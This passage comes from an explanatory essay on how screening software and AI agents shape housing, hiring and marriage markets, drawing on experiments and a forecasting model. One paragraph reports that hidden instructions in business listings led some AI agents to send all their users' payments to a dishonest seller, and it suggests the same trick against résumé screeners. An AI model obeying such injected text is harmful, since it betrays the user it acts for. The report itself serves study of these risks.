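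An individual landlord can listen to an unusual story and make an exception for one person, while a company that uses software has to define exceptions in advance for whole categories of people. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many landlords began to blame foreclosures on predatory lending and judged them less harshly. A company can write a rule that ignores foreclosures from those years, but it is unlikely to have one for a tenant whose roommate disappeared without paying.

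A review on the legal website Jotwell describes this as discretion moving to an earlier stage, where it relies on cultural stereotypes about who deserves a second chance. Applicants with a familiar misfortune may therefore do better under automated rules than those with a rare one. *Getting to Home* (Greene et al., 2024) also found that landlords treated negative records differently depending on the size and structure of their organization. The same record could keep someone out of a large apartment complex but not a house with a single owner.

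These interviews explain how companies make decisions. They do not count how many applicants benefit from exceptions or where the others end up living.

### Where do rejected applicants go?

A rejection changes where someone lives only if other landlords nearby reject them too. If landlords decided independently, a fall in the acceptance rate from 74% to 62% would raise the average number of applications needed from about 1.4 to 1.6. The applicant would lose some time and perhaps pay another fee. But if every large landlord in an area buys similar reports and uses similar cutoffs, an applicant rejected by one will probably be rejected by the others. They would then have to rent from a landlord who does not screen, and So notes that these landlords' homes may be substandard.

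Research that So cites found that only about half of small landlords check credit, eviction or criminal records through screening software. If most of the landlords who do not check are in poorer neighborhoods, screening scores would push people with records there. Researchers could test this by comparing the later addresses of applicants who scored just above and just below a landlord's cutoff, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar.

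The evidence on where rejected applicants go is mostly anecdotal. SafeRent, a screening company, settled a lawsuit alleging that its scores discriminated by race and income. Fortune (2024) reports that under the settlement it can no longer put a score in certain reports, including those on applicants who use vouchers. One of the plaintiffs, Louis, eventually found an apartment through Facebook Marketplace that cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area.

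## What changes when AI agents do the searching and choosing?

People who use a recommender still open the listings, judge them, write to the employer or landlord and decide. An AI agent does some or all of this for them. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An agent can read every vacancy on a job board, ask the employer questions, write the application, negotiate over pay and, if its user allows it, accept an offer. The employer may have an agent too, and the two agents can then settle part of the match before any person sees it.

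Agents already do some of this work in hiring. The recruitment companies PSG Global Solutions and micro1 have used them to interview applicants for real jobs. In April 2023, the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes applications. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, announced in October 2024, finds candidates and drafts messages to them for recruiters. In all these cases, a person still decides whom to hire.

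Zillow's ChatGPT app, launched in October 2025, is closer to a recommender than an agent. Users describe the home they want and get listings, but go to Zillow to arrange a visit. In dating, Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, suggested in May 2024 that people's AI "concierges" might one day date one another and report back on whom to meet. The experiments on agents come from hiring and from markets for goods, so they apply to dating and housing only by analogy.

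### If attention was the limit

Cheremukhin and colleagues argue that the work of judging candidates limits people's search for a partner. If they are right, AI agents could change marriage more than apps did, because agents could reduce the work of judging candidates as well as finding them. In the researchers' model, people would then become more selective and sorting would rise.

But agents can use up the other side's attention. Suppose a recruiter gets 59 applications and has time to read 20. If applicants' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of those 20 averages 0.95. An agent that read all 59 and judged them as well as the recruiter would find a best applicant averaging 0.98. Now suppose the applicants also use agents, and each applies to ten times as many jobs. The recruiter gets 590 applications and still reads 20, so the chance that the recruiter reads a given application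 falls from 34% to 3%. Applicants send ten times as many applications, but none of them is more likely to be read than before.

People who use agents also still have to learn some things themselves. A couple, for example, has to spend time together to find out whether they suit each other. In the model by Antler and colleagues, when introductions become faster but this learning does not, marriages between people of different backgrounds become rarer.

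### What AI interviewers did for hiring

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI voice agent in job interviews, one of the most labor-intensive parts of hiring. About 70,000 people had applied through PSG for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the agent, or a choice between the two. The agent used the recruiters' question guide and told applicants that it was an AI. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, after reviewing each interview and the applicant's results on a language and analytical test.

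Among applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% got an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In the version revised in September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

The AI interviews covered more topics on average, which may explain the result. Recruiters may also have been more lenient with people they had not interviewed themselves. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still be working there a month later. Leniency alone would not produce these differences.

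More offers do not necessarily mean more employment. Recruiters judged each applicant against a standard, so an offer to one person did not directly take a job from another. But if PSG's clients need a fixed number of staff, they can now fill the same posts from fewer applicants, about 10.3 per offer instead of 11.5. Recruiters also still had to review the AI interviews, which took them about twice as long, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

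When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which employers treat that choice as evidence about the applicant. In the model, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, even when everyone understands what the choice reveals.

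In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether better information about the same applicants improves hiring. At micro1, where two of the four researchers hold positions, 1,108 candidates for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each candidate's résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw a report on the interview. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The difference is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

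This fits the view that recruiters lack information more than applicants, although the experiment did not test the effect of more applicants alone.

The interviews also moved some of the work of screening to the applicants. In a second experiment with 34,493 applications, three-quarters of invited applicants did not complete the 30-to-40-minute interview. Aka and colleagues also cite *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment in which requiring an AI-assessed interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to drop out.

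Applicants who completed the interview and failed were more likely to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later than those who never completed it (21% versus 16%). Aka and colleagues take this as a sign that the people who finished were searching harder. If applicants could send an agent to the interview, completing it would no longer be a sign of a harder search.

### What a tailored application used to prove

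Written applications have already lost some of their value in this way. In economics, a signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality. Suppose a freelance programmer earns $100 from winning a job, and tailoring a proposal to the job raises the chance of winning from 10% to 20%, so tailoring is worth $10. A skilled programmer can see what the job needs and writes the proposal in time worth $5, while an unskilled one would need time worth $20. Only the skilled programmer gains by tailoring, so employers can infer skill from a tailored proposal. If an LLM writes tailored proposals for free, everyone sends one, and employers can no longer use them to identify skilled programmers.

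In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert used an LLM to rate how closely each proposal for a coding job on Freelancer.com fitted the advertisement. Before LLMs spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterward, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job.

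Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by building a model of the market from the earlier data and removing the proposals' signal entirely. In the model, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5%, partly because employers chose more on price and more able workers tend to charge more. But the total gain to workers and employers fell only 1%.

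The 19% and 14% figures come from this simulation, not from records of hiring after LLMs arrived. They probably overstate the effect in most labor markets, because employers can often check degrees and references, whereas on Freelancer.com, reputation and other visible traits explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The loss should be greatest for people whose records give little evidence of how well they would do the job they want, such as those changing occupation. If employers respond by relying more on past job titles, LLMs could reduce labor mobility even while increasing the number of applications.

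### Screeners that favor their own writing

LLMs may read job applications as well as write them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several LLMs write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. When the same LLMs then compared résumés, most of them strongly favored their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The results were less consistent when an LLM compared its own version with another LLM's.

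In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same LLM the employer used to screen them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Because a shortlist has a fixed number of places, this advantage comes at other applicants' expense and would disappear if everyone used the same LLM. Telling the screening LLM to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its bias toward its own writing by 17% to 63%. The study used LLMs that are now old, such as GPT-4o, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

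The screening procedure also affects who advances. Gao and Jiang's *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares a single LLM judgment with a discussion between two agents, one for the employer and one for the candidate. Across 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs, the discussion raised the share that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Claude Opus 4.7. Among 191 borderline pairs, the share rose from 4.5% to 26.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 6.5% to 16.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. The discussion also rejected some applications that the single judgment had passed. Advancing more people is not necessarily better, but two employers with the same LLM and the same applicants could end up with different shortlists if they used different procedures.

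### When many firms use the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can lower the overall quality of hiring even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgment it replaces.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A screener either ranks the candidates correctly or puts the best one last. Each firm's own recruiter is right 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. A shared AI model is right 80% of the time, but its errors are the same for both firms. The table shows a firm's average gain.

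| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| This firm uses the model | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Each firm gains by switching to the model, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each gets 5.0 instead of 5.2. Two recruiters both miss the best candidate only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), because one often catches the other's mistake, while two firms sharing the model both miss the candidate 20% of the time.

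The loss here is small, and if the model were right more than 84% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it. Two recent papers support this more moderate view. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that several algorithms gather information better than a single one that is only about as good as each of them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in its model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

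The effect on individual applicants can be much larger. The table shows the share of applicants whom no firm shortlists if every firm shortlists a quarter of its applicants.

| Firms applied to | Firms judge independently | All firms use one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 24% | 75% |
| 10 | 6% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 75% |

Having firms use different LLMs helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms that each shortlisted a quarter of applicants with a randomly chosen LLM. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. The LLMs made similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two LLMs that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate LLMs had more similar errors, so better models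 may not solve the problem.

More recent LLMs show the same pattern. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models, all released in 2025 or later, choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. If each model had picked between the two candidates at random, about 1% would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and 17.3% after it.

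Most of that increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications. This may be partly an improvement, because a weaker candidate should lose to a stronger one everywhere. But candidates aged 45 to 58 were excluded 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. Qualifications can't explain that difference, because the researchers changed only the name and graduation date on otherwise identical profiles.

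In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used about 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 to measure how often people were rejected from every position they applied to. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applications, using older machine-learning models, not LLMs, to score how people played online games. Its software rejected 42% of applications on average. At that rate, if the decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four. The actual share was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

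One reason an applicant's rejections may be linked is that pymetrics reused game results for up to 330 days, so a poor performance on one day affected every application in that period. By contrast, when Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study of 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, the rejections looked independent of one another.

Submitting more applications still helped. In a simulation with 939 of the pymetrics applicants, 52 of the 495 models recommended even the least successful applicant. But applicants would have needed 25 applications, not 10, to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%.

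Monoculture affects who gets the jobs more than how many jobs there are. If 20 firms shortlist the same people, most of them can accept only one offer, so the firms have to look further down their lists. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which applicants do better on average under monoculture, because those with several offers can choose among them. But the people at the bottom of every list do worse, and may be out of work for much longer.

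### When both sides have agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Microsoft released the simulation publicly. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among up to 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as live music, and their agent had to ask the businesses' agents about features and prices. The best LLMs came close to the highest possible benefit for customers when a perfect search tool gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, but they did worse with an ordinary keyword search.

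When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most LLMs contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. So agents, like people, can have limited attention, although newer LLMs can probably handle longer lists.

The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Although the businesses in this test were identical, the agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the LLM, and almost never chose the third. A job market run this way would reward employers for making offers quickly, as the gastroenterology market did before it had a clearinghouse. Programmers might fix this by requiring agents to wait for several offers, but candidates could not wait if their offers expired quickly.

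Agents may also bargain unequally. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, with no human approval of individual deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In two parallel runs that did not lead to real exchanges, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, or a smaller one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12.

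Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents may not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence is limited. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the survey does not show whether people noticed a small difference or none.

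Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference in Project Deal. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on bargaining between firms, cites experiments by Alex Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially with the person the agent represented. If both the model and its instructions matter, differences in people's income and education could affect the pay and rent their agents negotiate. The effect would be smaller where employers use fixed pay scales or landlords do not negotiate.

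### Would agents make matching almost free?

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) give the economic case for agents in *The Coasean Singularity*. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because of the costs of using markets, including the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. In a workshop presentation of the paper, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out that many of these transaction costs are labor costs. If AI can do that labor, the costs could fall dramatically.

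AI agents could also allow new kinds of market by making it easier to find out what people want and verify who they are. For example, a clearinghouse needs people to rank their options, but few have time to rank hundreds of apartments. An agent could interview its user, read every listing and submit a ranked list, and landlords' agents could do the same for applicants. However, a landlord who could fill a home sooner outside the clearinghouse would have a reason to leave it.

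Shahidi and colleagues also warn that agents can cause congestion by making it easier to apply, and that sellers may make prices harder to compare. They regard the net effect on welfare as an open question. *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, adds that users may not know whether an agent found the best offer or has an incentive to promote sponsored ones. A dating company that earns money from monthly subscriptions has less reason to build an agent that finds a lasting partner quickly.

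Agents can also be deceived. In Magentic Marketplace, some businesses added invented awards or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led agents running on GPT-4o to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Applicants could try the same tricks on a résumé screener, and people with false dating profiles could try them on an AI matchmaker.

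Horton and colleagues also mention an essay in which the novelist Kurt Vonnegut describes the pleasure of going out to buy an envelope. People enjoy some of what economists count as a cost of search. Few people would miss filling in job applications, but many may prefer to do some of their own searching for a home, and few would want an agent to choose their spouse.

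## What can this record tell forecasters about AI agents?

In *The Strength of Absent Ties* (2017), the economists Hergovich and Ortega predicted that online dating would lead to more interracial marriages, fewer divorces and more marriages overall. They pointed out that people used to marry acquaintances or friends of friends, most of whom were of their own race, while dating sites introduce strangers. Their predictions can be checked against later data.

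### A model of rapid integration

In the model, everyone has a position on two personality scales and wants to marry the person closest to them, whatever that person's race. People can marry only someone they know. Two people of the same race know each other with probability *p*, and two people of different races with a lower probability *q*. Online dating raises *q* and changes nothing else.

Suppose there are two races of 50 people, everyone knows everyone in their own race, and online dating gives each person one acquaintance of the other race on average, so *q*, the chance that two people of different races know each other, is 0.02. If people can marry only their direct acquaintances, about 2% of marriages will be interracial. If they can also marry a friend's friend, one acquaintance of the other race connects them to everyone of that race. The chance that two people of different races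 have no link, directly or through a friend, is 0.98<sup>99</sup>, or about 14%. The share of interracial marriages rises to about 46%, close to the 50% that random pairing would produce.

Hergovich and Ortega expected the real effect to fall between these two results. They reasoned that couples who met online would introduce their friends to one another, and some of those friends would marry.

| Prediction | What happened |
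|---|---|
| More interracial marriages | The share rose, but studies of dating platforms disagree about whether they contributed |
| Fewer divorces | Relationships that began online were no more or less likely to end, and estimates of the platforms' effect on divorce differ in sign |
| More marriages | Marriages per 1,000 Americans fell from 6.9 in 2017 to 6.1 in 2023 |

The rise in intermarriage has been gradual. Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia* (2017) reports that 3% of American newlyweds had a spouse of another race or ethnicity in 1967, and 17% did in 2015. *Homogamy in U.S. Marriages, 2019* (Carlson, 2021) puts the share at 19% in 2019. The share rose at about the same pace from 2015 to 2019 as from 2000 to 2015, although online dating had become much more common. Pew gives other reasons for the long rise. The population became more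 diverse, and the share of non-Black adults who would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person fell from 63% in 1990 to 14%.

Hergovich and Ortega tested their first prediction by using broadband as a stand-in for online dating. After controls, each additional broadband line per 100 people raised the share of married people in interracial marriages by about 0.05 percentage points three years later. The estimate looks too large to reflect online dating alone. In a state that added 25 lines per 100 people, the share would rise by 1.3 points. Only about 3% of marriages are new each year, so to produce that rise, the interracial share of new marriages would have had to increase by 4 points at once and stay there for thirteen years. If a fifth of the newly married couples had met online, the interracial share among those couples would have had to be 20 points higher than otherwise.

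### Where the model went wrong

The model's prediction of rapid integration depended on people dating friends of friends. But as Hergovich and Ortega acknowledge, a person who meets a stranger on an app does not usually get to date the stranger's friends. The share of couples who met through friends also fell while dating apps spread, so the route that made integration fast in the model was becoming less common.

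The model also assumes that people do not care about race when they choose among the people they know. Hergovich and Ortega mention race filters only in a footnote because, they say, many sites suggest partners at random. They report similar results when they add racial preferences as a weight on each potential partner, but a filter is stronger than a weight because it removes people from the pool.

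Even without filters, more contact may not lead to more marriages. Goldman and colleagues found no evidence that more contact between Black and White Americans increased marriages between them. Goldman also told the Harvard Gazette (*Why are white-Black marriage rates so low?*, 2026) that dating apps ask users to set a search radius, which limits them to people who live nearby. An app may therefore reproduce much of a city's segregation.

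The best evidence for the model's premise comes from Ciscato (2024), *Assessing racial and educational segmentation in large marriage markets*, which uses how long relationships last to infer why people pair within their race. If same-race couples are common because they are better suited, they should break up less often than mixed couples. Similar breakup rates would suggest that they are common because people of the same race meet more easily. Using couples from the How Couples Meet survey, the paper found only weak evidence of same-race preferences. Without any obstacles to meeting, the share of same-race matches would fall from 88.2% to 55.5%, close to the 53.3% that random pairing would produce.

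These results can be reconciled because a "meeting cost" in Ciscato's model can include anything that stops a relationship from starting but does not make it more likely to end. Suppose only one person in five would consider a partner of another race, and those who do are as happy as anyone else. Mixed couples will be rare but will last as long as other couples, so the model may count the other four people's reluctance as a meeting cost, even though showing them more profiles would not change their minds.

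Ciscato's simulations also suggest why the other two predictions failed. When people in the model can meet someone of another race as easily as someone of their own, relationships become shorter and fewer people have a partner, because people can be more selective. Hergovich and Ortega ruled this out by assuming that everyone would rather marry anybody than stay single.

### A forecast in four steps

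Hergovich and Ortega went almost directly from new contacts to a new society. A forecast about AI agents can be more careful by estimating four numbers separately:

1. **Adoption** is the share of new couples or hires that agents will handle by a given date.
2. **The effect per new match** is how much the matches that agents make differ from other new matches.
3. **The spillover correction** is the share of that difference that changes in other people's matches cancel out.
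4. **Turnover** is the share of all existing couples or jobs that is new each year.

The change among new matches is the product of the first two numbers, minus the spillovers. Turnover then determines how much of that change reaches the stock of all matches.

Suppose that over ten years agents go steadily from arranging no new marriages to arranging half of them, and that the marriages they arrange are 5 percentage points more likely than other new marriages to be between people with different levels of education. Part of this gap arises because agents attract people who are open to such marriages, which leaves fewer of them for everyone else. If that offsets a fifth of the gap, the net effect is 4 points among the marriages agents arrange. The share of such marriages among all new marriages therefore rises by 2 points. Because couples marry and separate slowly, the share among all existing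 couples rises by only 0.3 points.

The same calculation works for jobs. Here the outcome is the share of hires that bring someone into a new occupation, and the stock is the share of all workers whose current job began that way.

| | Marriages | Jobs, small spillovers | Jobs, large spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new matches handled by agents after ten years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between agents' matches and other new matches | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
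| Share of the gap offset by other people's matches | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Change among all new matches | 2 points | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Share of the stock that is new each year | 3% | 20% | 20% |
| Change in the stock after ten years | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

The effect on jobs is about four times as large as the effect on marriages because jobs turn over faster. Repeated moves by the same people would lower the 1.3 points slightly, to about 1.1 if a quarter of workers replaced their jobs at a rate of 50% a year and the rest at 10%.

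The last column shows that large spillovers can cancel the advantage of faster turnover. Spillovers that large are plausible. In the Danish job-search trial, where most job seekers got advice, those who got it did no better than their unadvised neighbors. Forecasters who want to improve a jobs forecast should therefore start with spillovers.

For marriage, slow turnover among couples limits the effect, whatever the other numbers are. Even if every new couple used an agent from next year, a net effect of 4 points would change the share among all couples by only about 1 point in ten years. If couples used agents as in the first column and use then stopped spreading, the share among all couples would change by about 0.75 points in twenty years.

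The direction of the effect is much harder to forecast than its limits. There is no evidence in the record that agents would make couples more mixed, so the gap of 5 points could just as well be −5. A reasonable range for new marriages might run from −2 to +2 points, which still excludes the large and rapid change that Hergovich and Ortega's model produces.

### Choosing a past case

Forecasters often start from what usually happened in similar past cases, so their estimates depend heavily on which cases they treat as similar. For example, full broadband coverage in Norway changed the share of employed people who switched employer by 0.1 percentage points, while the gastroenterology clearinghouse raised the share of fellows who changed hospital by about 8 points.

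It makes more sense to choose a case by what the agent does than by the market it works in.

| What the agent does | Closest past case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests options, and the person chooses | Dating apps and the Swedish job recommender | Small or uncertain effects |
| Makes it easier to find vacancies | Norwegian broadband | Unemployed people found work more often, but employed people did not change jobs more |
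| Gives similar advice to many people | Danish job-search cards | The gain disappeared where most people had advice |
| Screens applicants for a landlord | Tenant risk scores | Landlords accepted fewer people with records, but nobody knows where those people went |
| Submits rankings and accepts the result | Gastroenterology clearinghouse | More doctors changed hospital |

Dating agents that rank candidates and arrange a first date for two people are like a recommender, because either person can still walk away. Agents that submit rankings and sign leases for landlords and tenants are closer to a clearinghouse. An update could move a product from one row to another, for example by letting a job-search agent accept offers.

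The cases in the table are also unusual, because researchers mostly study systems that attracted many users or had government backing. Most dating sites and job boards that failed left no data on their effects. An average of the successful cases would therefore overstate the effect of a typical new agent. Forecasters can correct for this at the adoption step by allowing for the chance that people never use the agent much.

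### What is likely to carry over

A system's design can determine whether it increases or reduces sorting. The platforms that Hwang and colleagues studied had estimated effects in both directions, and their users' preferences and filters also mattered. An AI agent will need a rule for what to do when its user prefers a particular race, school or neighborhood. It might treat the preference as absolute, weigh it against other traits, or ignore it because the company forbids using it. Forecasters who don't specify this rule can't predict with much confidence whether agents will increase or reduce sorting.

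Small trials will probably continue to overstate gains, because spillovers grow as more people use a system. Early users may also be unusually skilled at instructing software, which would inflate trial results even without spillovers. Forecasters can allow for both problems by treating a small trial's result as the upper end of the range.

National effects will also remain hard to see. The share of newlyweds with a spouse of another race or ethnicity has been rising by about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would rise 4 points in ten years, twice the effect on new marriages in the example. If the background rise slowed by half while agents added 2 points, the national trend would look unchanged.

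### What may be different about agents

Agents could spread much faster than dating platforms. The share of new different-sex couples who met through online dating took 22 years to rise from 2% to 39%. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 62% of Americans reported using generative AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

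Using a chatbot is very different from letting an agent find a job or a spouse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, but that their use of agents was still at an early stage. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the shift to agents to the beginning of 2026. It reports that people who are not software developers were the fastest-growing group using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although software was still its main use. Forecasters should therefore use data on what people let agents do, and treat general AI use only as a sign of how quickly agent use could grow.

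Delegating choices to an agent may also strengthen preferences that people act on inconsistently. A person who slightly prefers graduates may still choose someone without a degree whose profile makes them laugh. Suppose 40% of suitable candidates have no degree, and a person choosing for themselves picks one of them 25% of the time. An agent that treats the preference as a rule would never pick one. But an agent that asks what the person liked about past partners might discover that the degree never mattered. Platform data cannot show which will happen, because platform users see profiles and choose for themselves.

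When many people's agents use the same model, its mistakes do not average out, just as they don't when employers use the same screening software. An update to the model could also change thousands of decisions on the same day, so the effects of agents could jump or change direction even if the number of users stayed the same. Platforms changed their rankings too, but each user still made the final choice. An update does at least give researchers a precise date for comparing outcomes before and after it.

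### Are platforms a fair comparison?

In a widely discussed essay, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They expect its "transformative economic and societal impacts" to take decades, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, explains that they distinguish between AI methods, the applications built on them and the adoption of those applications, which each move at their own speed. They also expect people and organizations to stay in control, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

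On this view, platforms are a fair comparison for AI agents. The internet could connect strangers in 1995, but it took decades for most people to feel comfortable meeting a spouse online. Agents would face similar delays while families, employers and courts decided what to accept from them. The small effects in the record would also be typical, because people adapt a new tool to their existing habits.

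*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposing case, that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well because they depended on people's work and participation. Earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people to move into others, but AI could replace people in almost all cognitive work. Competition would push firms to hand decisions to AI, because close human oversight would make them slower than their rivals. As businesses came to rely less on people, they could use their growing economic power to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to reverse.

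Competition for candidates could push employers to use AI agents. If one employer's agent can make offers within an hour, an employer whose managers meet once a week will lose candidates and have a reason to let an agent decide too. Applicants would then need agents to respond in time. Similar pressure led employers in gastroenterology to make offers earlier and earlier. Dating apps put less pressure on people, because someone who stays off them can still meet a partner elsewhere.

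Kulveit and colleagues also include companionship among the things that machines may provide more competitively than people. If some people chose an AI companion and never looked for a spouse, there would be fewer new marriages even if nothing changed about who married whom. The four-step forecast misses this effect because it starts with the couples who marry.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, notes that they share the idea of uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human influence. A forecaster who finds the rest of the argument convincing still has to estimate how likely that progress is. Kulveit and colleagues also describe pressures that would apply to the whole economy, and the effects on a single market could be small for a long time.

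*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents. It also says that deferring to an AI is not necessarily a loss of control, but becomes a problem when it distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgments that do not reflect their values. A man who lets an agent shortlist apartments by his own criteria gives up little control, but he loses more if the agent wrongly persuades him that a neighborhood he would like is dangerous.

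Companies may also decide how far delegation goes. *Agentic AI* (2026) discusses whether users' agents or the platforms they act on will prevail, and compares this contest with spam filtering, where users got cleaner inboxes but lost the ability to influence the rules. A dating company could similarly block outside agents and offer only its own, which would let it control both adoption and the agent's default settings.

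Platforms seem a reasonable comparison for how AI agents might affect marriage over the next ten years. Even if people adopted agents much faster than platforms, slow turnover in marriages would limit the change, unless AI also caused many more people to separate or stay single. Platforms are a weaker comparison for hiring, because a large employer can hand over its screening in a single purchase, and a fifth of jobs are new each year. Screening software is a closer one.

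### What to record before agents spread

Researchers studying dating apps had to use data collected for other purposes. Hwang and colleagues used internet searches because the companies own the figures on each platform's use by state and year. Researchers studying AI agents will have the same problem unless surveys, companies and employment services start recording the relevant data now.

**Forecasters need baselines with fixed definitions.** *Homogamy in U.S. Marriages, 2022* (Loo, 2024) reports that 22.4% of newlyweds and 13.2% of couples married for more than a year were racially or ethnically mixed. Carlson's figures for 2019 were 19% and 10%. Turnover would explain only about 1 point of the roughly 3-point rise among longer-married couples, because new marriages would have replaced about 9% of existing ones in three years and were mixed about 10 points more often. The Census Bureau changed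 how it collects and codes data on race in 2020, and many more people now count as multiracial, which probably explains much of the rest of the rise. An analyst who ignored the change could mistake it for an effect ten times as large as the one in the marriage example.

Carlson and Loo also seem to define a same-age couple differently. Carlson counts a husband up to five years older than his wife as the same age, while Loo describes a limit of one year. Yet the share of newlyweds counted as the same age was 60% in 2019 and 63% in 2022. A much narrower definition should have produced a much lower share, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. Publishing the code and keeping the original categories would prevent this confusion.

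Surveys of new couples, hires and tenants should ask whether an AI agent found the other party, wrote to them, negotiated or accepted on someone's behalf. They should also ask how many alternatives the person looked at. Asking only whether people "used AI" would group someone who used it to correct the spelling in a message with someone whose agent chose the recipient. Surveys also need to include single people and ask whether they are looking for a partner, since any effect of AI companions would show up first among them.

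**Access to platform data.** Companies could give approved researchers counts of users and of matches made by agents, by region and month, without identifying the users. Researchers also need the dates of model updates, the default settings and the rules for handling preferences about race or other traits. Linking a sample of consenting users to later marriage, employment or address records would show whether their matches lasted.

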